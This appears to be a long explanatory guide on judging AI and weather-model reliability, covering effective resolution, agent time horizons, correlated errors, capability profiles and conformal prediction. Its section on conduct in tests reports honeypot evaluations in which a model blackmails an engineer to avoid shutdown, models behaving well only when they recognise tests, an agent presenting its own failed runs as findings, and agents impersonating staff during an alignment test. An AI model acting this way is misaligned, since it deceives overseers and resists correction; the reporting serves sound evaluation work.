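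### The finest detail a weather model resolves

Meteorologists can break a wind map down into waves of different lengths. Waves thousands of kilometres long make up the large high- and low-pressure systems, and shorter ones make up fronts and storms. An *energy spectrum* shows how much of the wind's kinetic energy is at each wavelength. Over much of the range, halving the wavelength cuts the energy to about an eighth, so a model can lose most of its small-scale energy with little effect on its total energy.

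A model's *effective resolution* is the finest detail it truly resolves. To measure it, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, divide the energy in a model's forecasts by the energy in ERA5 at each wavelength. The effective resolution is the wavelength at which this ratio drops below 50% and stays there for five steps of the spectrum. They applied this to a year of daily forecasts of the wind about 5.5 kilometres up:

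| Model | 12 hours ahead (km) | 5 days ahead (km) | 10 days ahead (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| NeuralGCM | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 486 | 505 |
| GraphCast | 320 | 870 | 1,127 |
| FuXi | 334 | 726 | 3,128 |

NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest. Its grid is coarser than the others', so 315 kilometres is the finest resolution it could have had. HRES was also at its resolution limit throughout the forecast. The three purely data-driven models lost detail as the forecast went on.

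The main cause is training on squared error, which favours an average of the possible outcomes, as it did with record temperatures. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a wind of 10 metres per second to either of two neighbouring valleys, and will leave the other calm. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 5 metres per second in both valleys, but those winds would have half the energy of the real storm, because energy is proportional to the square of the speed.

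FuXi's maps aren't smooth, despite its figure of 3,128 kilometres. Ten days ahead, they had too much energy at the finest scales, which may be noise from the model's grid. Its winds also no longer matched its pressure patterns. The mismatch was 29 metres per second larger than in ERA5, compared with 0.2 for HRES, so the extra detail probably isn't real weather.

In *WP-MIP*, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) found the same smoothing in the AI models that national weather centres are developing. Ten days ahead, all of them had too little energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 kilometres. The China Meteorological Administration's model was the smoothest, losing energy at wavelengths below about 8,000 kilometres, yet it also had the lowest temperature errors beyond day seven. A buyer who chose by average error would have picked the model with the least detail. Some centres steer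 a physics-based model towards an AI model's large-scale forecast. These hybrids kept much more of the small-scale energy, and their temperature errors were only 0.1 to 0.2 °C larger than those of the AI models that guided them.

Smoothing isn't always a fault, because nobody can predict ten days ahead which valley a storm will hit. HRES's small storms look realistic at that range, but most will be in the wrong place. Effective resolution therefore limits how much detail a forecast could get right, but doesn't show that the detail is right. The officer can test the detail by blurring some past forecasts and comparing both versions with rain gauge readings. If the blurred version is at least as accurate, she shouldn't take the detail at face value.

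She could reasonably use a ten-day GraphCast forecast to judge whether the region will have a wet spell, but not whether the rain will fall on her hills. She should also expect a model that produces smooth forecasts to underestimate the strongest winds and heaviest rain, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to close a bridge or how high to build a flood wall.

### Whether small errors grow upward

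In the atmosphere's butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows quickly around thunderstorms, then spreads to larger scales until it changes the position of whole weather systems. Kinetic energy also moves, on balance, from small scales to large ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four AI ensembles reproduce both processes by comparing 50 five-day forecasts from each with the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

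In all four AI models, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, with the differences between ensemble members shifting towards longer wavelengths as the forecasts went on. Chen and colleagues also conclude that AI models fail to reproduce the fast early growth of errors at small scales, but only NeuralGCM's results really test this. At a wavelength of 400 kilometres, its ensemble version started with less than a tenth of the IFS's spread, and the spread didn't grow as it should have. The other three (GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3) started with about as much spread as that scale can hold, so it had little room to grow.

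These three had realistic amounts of energy but didn't move it realistically. Small-scale energy fell over time in the IFS, but it built up in GenCast and AIFS-ENS and stayed roughly level in FourCastNet 3. Chen and colleagues suspect the random noise that GenCast and AIFS-ENS use to make their members differ, because the noise at one point is unrelated to the noise at the next. NeuralGCM's small-scale energy did fall, though it had too little at wavelengths below about 570 kilometres. (A fall isn't proof of upward transfer, since a model can also lose energy by damping it.)

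All the forecasts started on one date, 26 June 2021, so the results may not hold for other seasons. The ensembles appear sound for large weather systems, because all four closely matched the IFS at wavelengths above about 800 kilometres. Local detail calls for more caution, because NeuralGCM's members may agree too closely on where local storms will form, and small features late in a GenCast or AIFS-ENS forecast may be artefacts. These faults matter most in situations where nobody has scored the forecasts.

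### How long a task an agent can complete

For AI agents, the relevant scale is often task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon isn't how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

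METR describes each agent with a curve on which the chance of success at a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

With *h* = 27 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.84, the 80% horizon is 5.2 hours. For 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25, which becomes 0.192 when raised to the power 1/0.84, and 27 × 0.192 = 5.2. For 99% success, the horizon is 27 × 0.0042 = 0.11 hours, or about 7 minutes.

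Suppose the officer wants an agent to rewrite the program that collects the gauge readings, a job that would take a programmer about five hours. If the job resembles METR's tasks, the agent has roughly an 80% chance of success. If nobody can check the result and she needs a 99% chance of success, she can only give the agent jobs that would take a programmer seven minutes or less.

Splitting the job into seven-minute pieces doesn't solve this. There would be about 46 pieces, and if each has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.99⁴⁶ ≈ 63%, which is lower than the 80% for the whole job. Splitting helps only if someone checks each piece and fixes any failure before going on.

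### Why the 99% horizon depends on the curve

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a simpler curve. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, as if the task were a chain of steps and a slip at any of them ruined it. Success then halves with every additional *h* of task length:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*), so *t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

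With *h* = 27 hours, this gives 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%.

Ord has since given up the constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as the task goes on. In this curve, *t*/*h* is raised to a power *k*, and *k* = 1 means a constant rate. Hamilton found values of *k* significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, so agents are most likely to fail early in a task. All three curves below have the same 50% horizon of 27 hours:

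| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 8% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.84 | 5.2 hours | 7 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 22% |

The longest estimate is about twice the shortest at 80% and 17 times the shortest at 99%. The data are evidence against a constant rate, but they can't show which of the other two curves is right. METR's curve fits slightly better, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. In the fits he discusses, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of that from METR's curve, a bigger gap than in the table. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

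The slope of the curve also matters. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, imply a slope of about 0.6. With that slope and a 50% horizon of 27 hours, METR's curve gives a horizon of 2.7 hours at 80% success and 46 seconds at 99%.

Fithian (2026) found another problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which refits results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. Two of the three 99% horizons in the table fall in that range. If a 25-minute task is barely harder than a 3-minute one, a tiny change in the required success rate can move the horizon from one to the other.

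METR showed in March 2026 that better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. It changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, though it had actually failed some. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve dropped more steeply without the failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled.

Estimates of how long people take are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in these estimates as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon, but buyers need the horizon to decide what to delegate today.

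In a list of limitations from January 2026, METR warns that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. It adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require far larger and better benchmarks, with about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths and faulty grading in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

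Real work can also be harder than the test. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which agents inside the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 0.84 should complete about 86% of three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the agents and the tasks both differ, but a gap in this direction isn't surprising. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and can be graded by software, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

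*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style ones and puts the gap at 33 to 41 times. That number deserves less weight because the METR-style horizons are extrapolations from other benchmarks. The officer would learn more by giving the agent twenty of the town's past jobs and counting how many it gets right.

### Errors over a thousand uses

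Solving a thousand separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR points out that it isn't a thousand-hour task, because someone could split the problems among a thousand workers. The important question is then how the errors add up.

Suppose the town uses a language model to text each of 1,000 households the address of its nearest open shelter, and each message has a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the officer should expect about ten wrong messages, though the number will usually fall between 4 and 16. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

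Whether this should change her decision depends on how the losses combine. If each wrong message harms one household and the harms add up, the threshold for relying on a message is the same whether she sends one or a thousand. But if a single error would ruin the whole operation, she has to consider the chance of no errors at all. For a 99% chance that all thousand messages are correct, the error rate can be at most about 1 in 100,000. By the 3/*n* rule, she would need about 300,000 test messages without an error to support a rate that low.

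Errors often have shared causes. Suppose the model's only errors come from an outdated list of open shelters, which makes every message wrong on 1% of nights. Each message still has a 99% chance of being right, and the average is still ten errors a night. But the errors all fall on about one night in 100, when all 1,000 households go to a locked building. Volunteers with phones can correct ten scattered errors, but not a thousand at once.

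Even a weak connection between errors matters when there are many uses. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors in *n* uses, each with error rate *f*, is

√(*n* × *f* × (1 − *f*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

With 1,000 messages, an error rate of 1% and no correlation, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 3.1. With a correlation of 0.01 it is 10.4, so a night with 30 errors is no longer remarkable. To estimate the correlation, she has to record the number of errors each night, not just a running total.

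Agents' errors cluster by task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again therefore helps less than it would if failures were independent. With an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, three attempts would all fail on 12.5% of tasks. If the agent always fails on a third of tasks and fails half the time on another third, three attempts all fail on 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/8 = 37.5% of tasks.

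### Accurate totals with inaccurate parts

Suppose a model estimates how many sandbags each of the 400 houses nearest the river will need. They need 50 each on average, or 20,000 in total. The estimate for a single house is typically off by 20 bags, and the errors are unrelated. Because many of them cancel, the typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of houses, to 20 × √400 = 400 bags. An officer ordering for all 400 houses can use the total, which is typically off by 2%, but a householder who relies on the figure for her own house faces a typical error of 40%.

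Now suppose every estimate is also 5 bags too low. A householder would hardly notice this beside an error of 20, but the total is now 2,000 bags short, five times its typical random error. Good estimates for single cases therefore don't guarantee a good total either. For an average over *n* cases with unrelated random errors, the root mean squared error is

√(bias² + spread² ÷ *n*)

With a bias of 5 bags and a spread of 20, the root-mean-square error is 20.6 bags for one house, 5.1 for the average of 400 houses, and still 5.0 for the average of 40,000.

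Averaging several models has the same limit if they share a bias, because the average keeps that bias however many models it includes. In *WP-MIP*, most of the AI models' forecasts became steadily colder as they went on. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues suggest that this drift came from training the models on ERA5 and then tuning them on other data with slightly different temperatures. The German weather service's AI model, which was trained on a different dataset, didn't drift.

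If the errors in the parts can cancel and nobody has scored the parts separately, an accurate total gives the officer no reason to trust any one part. The total could be exactly 20,000 bags because every house is right, or because half the houses get 40 bags too many and the other half get 40 too few. She could try to estimate the typical error per house from the error in the total, but she would have to assume that the errors are unrelated and unbiased, which she can't check from the total.

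The rule has an exception when errors can go in only one direction. Suppose the model sometimes misses people who need help but never counts anyone who doesn't. If its total for the street is three people short, no house on the street can be more than three short. Otherwise, she has to check the estimates for some individual houses. After the next flood, she could visit thirty houses chosen at random and compare the number of bags each used with the model's estimate.

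## Judging a general-purpose model from one field to another

The firm that sold the river model can list the rivers it trained on, but a language model comes with no such list. In one afternoon the flood officer could use the same model to translate an evacuation notice, add up sandbags and draft a reply to an angry resident, although nobody has said which of these it does reliably. Even if she has seen it translate fifty notices without a mistake, she needs an argument that success at translation makes success at arithmetic likely before she relies on it for the sandbags. A general impression that the model is clever is not enough. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that language models may solve very hard college-level mathematics and still get basic arithmetic wrong.

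### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Zhou and colleagues use the same 18 scales to rate what each task demands and what each model can do. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as understanding text, reasoning logically and working out what other people believe or want. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two are *atypicality*, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and *volume*, which reflects how long a competent person would need. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.

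Building a model's profile takes four steps:

1. A rater scores a large set of questions on every scale, following written descriptions with three examples for each level. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people on a sample.
2. The model answers all the questions, and the evaluator marks each answer right or wrong.
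3. For each scale, the evaluator keeps only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and works out the share of right answers at each level.
4. The evaluator fits an S-shaped curve to those shares. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve passes 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used to measure this. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because the share of right answers at each level would be the same.

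The invented profile below covers four of the scales. The estimated chance of success depends on the scale where the task comes closest to the model's limit, or exceeds it by the most. The estimate assumes that the odds of success are even when demand equals ability, and that they quadruple with each level the task is easier.

| | Understanding text | Working with quantities | Modelling other minds | Applied science | Chance of success |
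|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | |
| Add up the sandbags | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Summarise an engineer's report | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 84% |
| Persuade residents who refuse to leave | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 20% |

The profile also explains the low figure in the last row, since the task needs more insight into other people than the model has. An ability of 4 means that the model succeeds at level 4 only half the time, so the officer can't rely on it there. To meet her 95% threshold at these odds, a task has to be a little more than two levels below the model's ability on every scale, and only the sandbag task is.

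Even that verdict may be too generous, because adding up 400 estimates gives the model many more chances to make a mistake than adding up two, though it takes no more skill with numbers. Zhou and colleagues included the volume scale to capture this effect, and a profile without that scale will make long, simple jobs look safer than they are.

### How well the profiles predict success

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models, instead of using a weakest-scale rule like this one. Each statistical model learned from past results how to combine the 19 numbers to predict whether an answer would be right or wrong. They tested these predictors on familiar kinds of questions, on tasks they had kept out of training, and on whole benchmarks they had kept out. For comparison, they trained two other predictors on the wording of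 the questions. The scores below use the same ranking measure as those for the criminal-faces network. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| Predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, through a retrained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, through averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

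On familiar tasks, the retrained language model did as well as the demand ratings. The ratings had an advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the simpler text predictor did slightly worse than guessing. A model's average accuracy would score 0.5 in both cases because it can't rank individual questions.

The demand-based probabilities were also well calibrated. On new benchmarks, they differed from the observed frequencies by about four percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the retrained language model. That is accurate enough to forecast roughly how many of a thousand new questions a model will get right. It is less useful to someone with a 95% threshold, because a four-point error equals the difference between 95% and 99%, and the error on any single benchmark could be larger than the average.

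Prediction was worst for stronger models on unfamiliar tasks, which is where current users need it most. For GPT-4o, the ranking score fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, a stronger model trained to reason at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues put this down mainly to a shortage of hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and today's would pass far more of those questions. The scales have no upper limit in principle, and the researchers propose a second set of descriptions to divide up everything now rated 5 or above, but testing models at those levels would require harder questions.

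Some demands also tend to increase together. If nearly every question that needs a lot of abstraction also needs a lot of logic, you can't tell from a model's failures which of the two it lacks. The questions are also all text, with answers that software can grade, so a profile is weak evidence of how a model will do in a job that involves drawings or one in which the instructions change halfway through.

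### Profiles for jobs

Most offices have no set of rated questions that resemble their work. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, therefore asked 410 employees in six kinds of work what their jobs require. Each person picked the five most important activities in the job. For each activity, they chose five mental capabilities and divided 100 points among them. The researchers profiled six Google and OpenAI systems on the same capabilities, using about 19,500 benchmark questions. They calculated a system's suitability for an activity by averaging its capability scores, weighted by the employees' points.

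The team started with its own list of 18 capabilities. It dropped two because the two language models that rated the questions barely agreed on them. The other 16 overlapped so much in the questions that the team merged them into eight groups.

All six systems were strongest on factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak on planning, reasoning about the use of objects, and keeping track of objects out of view. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities because employees gave most of their points to much the same capabilities whatever the activity. This limits the method's usefulness for matching systems to jobs.

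The bigger limitation is that the points measure how important an ability is to a task, not how much of it the task demands. Persuading a neighbour to move her car and persuading a frightened man to leave his home might both get 60 points for social understanding, but the second is far harder. Prunty and colleagues say that their scores compare systems and don't give a probability of success, so the officer can't apply a threshold to them.

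Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. On the researchers' scale, the six systems averaged about 5.6 for factual memory and 0.3 for keeping track of objects. If an activity gives the two equal weight, a system with those scores gets about 2.9 overall, the same as a system that scores 2.9 on both. But the first system would probably fail wherever the activity requires even modest tracking of objects. The formula has a setting that gives weak capabilities more influence, but the user has to choose it.

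Prunty and colleagues recommend using their scores to decide what to pilot, which seems right. They also make a good case for valuing predictable failures over a high average score. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time with errors scattered at random, and another is right 80% of the time but errs only when a task involves dates. The second is easier to use safely, because the officer can do the tasks involving dates herself.

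### When a high ranking misleads

Many buyers rely on a league table instead of building profiles. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmark results into one number, but warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. The overall score can also mislead buyers choosing between general models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so a buyer who wanted a model for programming and looked only at the overall score would have picked the weaker one.

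Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

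Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so the 65% is not a probability that the work is good enough. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

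Newer models also fell short in the next round. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that top the index, met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Epoch's standard is that of one employer, and a town hall might accept work that Epoch would send back. But even a broader ranking of professional work can obscure a model's weakness in one field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but found it poor at software engineering.

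On other kinds of paid work, too, the best model may not be good enough. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and audio work. Fable 5, the best model measured at that point, matched or beat the paid professional on 15.8% of them. That was a big improvement on the 2.5% achieved by the best system when the test came out, but Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six.

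### What people expect after seeing a success

Most users see a model do one thing and guess what else it can do, without consulting profiles or rankings. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

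An invented example shows how this happens. People use a weak model only for 100 easy questions, and it gets 95 right. A stronger model gets 97 of those right, and its impressive answers encourage people to give it 100 more questions, of which it gets 80 right. If a right answer gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 9, the weak model is worth 95 − 5 × 9 = 50 units, and the stronger one is worth 177 − 23 × 9 = −30. The stronger model's users end up worse off, even though it is better at everything, because they trusted it with the second hundred questions.

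People may also rely more on a system in cases where they should be more cautious. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which people relied on a machine learning model more for cases unlike its training data than for familiar ones. One plausible reason is that people find unusual cases hard too, so they are less likely to challenge the model's answer.

Both studies tested models that are now old, and the second didn't concern language models. The problem may have changed since then. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the newest models still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer show up as simple errors. This is one experienced user's judgement, and a new experiment would be stronger evidence. If he is right, people now see fewer of the silly mistakes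 that used to make them cautious. The officer can protect herself by writing down what a new task requires before she sees the model do something impressive, and then testing the model on a few examples of that task.

### Conduct in tests and conduct in use

Besides testing whether a model can do a task, developers test whether it will do things it shouldn't. An agent with access to the town's email could, for example, hide a mistake. Tests for such behavior often use *honeypots*, invented situations that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an AI system learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair, which it could use for blackmail.

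*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to train this misconduct away. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the honeypot tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved properly reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

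Training on cases like the test nearly solved the problem by that score, but it did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on such cases, showed the same pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

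A different kind of training did carry over. The team wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on these matched the best honeypot result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. Its low honeypot score was stronger evidence of good behavior elsewhere because the training cases looked nothing like the honeypots, so the model couldn't have gotten that score by learning what to do in them. A buyer who hears that a model's misconduct rate is near zero should therefore ask whether the developer trained it on cases like those in the test.

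These experiments used Sonnet- and Haiku-class models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behavior in untested situations. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which is about other alignment work, likewise calls such evaluations "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

Small differences between a test and real use may matter. In one honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI system in the story wasn't named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Their earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, and good behavior in those conversations didn't carry over to situations in which the model could act.

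A harder problem arises if a model can tell a test from real use. This needn't involve any plan to deceive. If training mostly rewarded good conduct in situations with the marks of a test, such as a convenient secret and a villain, the good conduct may depend on those marks. Suppose the model recognises a share *r* of test cases and always behaves well in them, and in the rest misbehaves at the same rate *m* as in real use. Then

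rate seen in tests = (1 − *r*) × *m*

By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean tests would normally support a claim that the rate is at most 1%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the same record supports only a limit of 10%. If it recognises all of them, the record places no limit on *m*, and running more tests of the same kind won't help.

Kutasov and colleagues guarded against one version of this by experimenting on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. A more general precaution is to build tests from records of real use, which leaves the model little to recognise. Evaluators can then ask the model to sort test cases from real ones. If it does better than chance, the tests are recognisable. A score no better than chance is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model's conduct could depend on a cue that it doesn't report.

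However, realistic tests need firm barriers between the AI and real systems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records three events in October 2026 in which AI agents probed Epoch's real website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's alignment test. The agents reached no private data.

For the town's email agent, the officer could replay messages from past storms using the real names and tools, but with the sending function disconnected. She could then let the agent draft live messages for a few months while a clerk approves each one, and compare how often it oversteps in each setting. If it oversteps more often in live work, she should base her decision on the live rate.

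## Judging a single output

The flood officer knows from her records how often the peak model's outputs have been good enough on nights of heavy rain. Tonight she has a single output, 2.4 metres, and has to decide how much to trust it.

### Turning past errors into a range

*Conformal prediction* puts a range around an output so that the range contains the true value with a probability the user chooses in advance. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that it works with any model, because it uses only the model's past errors. If the officer wants a 90% range, she takes five steps:

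1. She collects nights of heavy rain that the firm didn't use to train the model. She has 99 of them.
2. For each night, she works out the size of the error, ignoring whether the output was too high or too low.
3. She sorts the errors from smallest to largest.
4. She adds one to the number of errors and multiplies by the chosen probability, rounding up if necessary: 100 × 0.9 = 90.
5. She takes the 90th smallest error, say 34 centimetres, and extends the range that far on either side of tonight's output.

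Tonight's range is therefore 2.06 to 2.74 metres. Once she knows tonight's error, she can add it to the list. If tonight is like the other nights, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The river is inside the range exactly when tonight's error takes one of the first 90 places, so the probability is 90%. (Tied errors can only raise the probability.) This argument requires the nights to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probability of the results.

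The argument doesn't require a good model. A model that output 1.5 metres every night would also get a valid 90% range, but the range might be two metres wide. If the model also outputs an uncertainty estimate each night, the officer can make the width vary by dividing each past error by that night's estimate and sorting the ratios instead. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, the range extends 20 centimetres either way on a night when the estimate is 10 centimetres, and 60 centimetres when it is 30.

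Since she mainly fears outputs that are too low, she can also sort the amounts by which the river exceeded the output. If the 90th smallest of her 99 figures is 25 centimetres, there is a 90% chance that the river will stay at or below 2.65 metres tonight. For a 99% chance, she has to use the 99th smallest, which is the largest on record. Her 99 nights can't support a finite limit for any chance above 99%, because that would require a 100th figure.

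These probabilities are averages over all the sets of 99 nights she might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how the true hit rate varies from set to set. With a 90% target, the true rate will usually lie between 83% and 95% for 99 nights, and between 88% and 92% for 1,000. With a 99% target and 99 nights, the true rate has a 5% chance of being below 97%, which agrees with the 3/*n* rule for clean records.

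### Groups and changes that break the guarantee

The guarantee is also an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If a method's ranges always contain the truth for the larger group and never for the smaller one, the method still has the promised 90% hit rate. The officer would be in this position if one night of heavy rain in ten had snow on the ground and the model always failed on those nights. Because she can see snow tonight, she can't use the 90% as the chance that tonight's range is right.

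*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee a hit rate for each individual case without further assumptions about the data. The rough reason is that the officer has never seen a night with exactly tonight's rain, soil and snow, so she can't use her records to rule out that the model always fails on such nights.

She can ask for a guarantee for each of a few groups, but that has difficulties too. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) put ranges around forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease would progress over up to four years. They compared a single cutoff for all patients with a separate cutoff for each group. In 57 of 68 checks, at least one of these standard methods fell short of its target for the group at highest risk, although the single cutoff met its target overall.

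A single cutoff makes the ranges too narrow for a group with unusually large errors. With a 90% target, the ranges contained the true value for only 83% of visits by patients with the most severe dementia ratings. Separate cutoffs for each group fail when a group is small. With a 95% target, those ranges contained the true value for only 58% of visits by people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. Even using the largest of *n* past errors as the cutoff gives a hit rate of only *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), so a 95% range needs at least 19 past cases. The officer's 12 nights of heavy rain on snow can support a 90% range if she uses the largest error, but not a 95% range.

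Zhong and colleagues fixed most of the shortfalls by pooling data and never letting a group's range be narrower than the general one. This brought the patients with severe ratings up to 90%, but their ranges became about twice as wide.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) reports both the overall hit rate and the hit rate for the worst-served group. It also reports how often a system declined to answer, which matters because a system can achieve a high hit rate by answering only easy cases.

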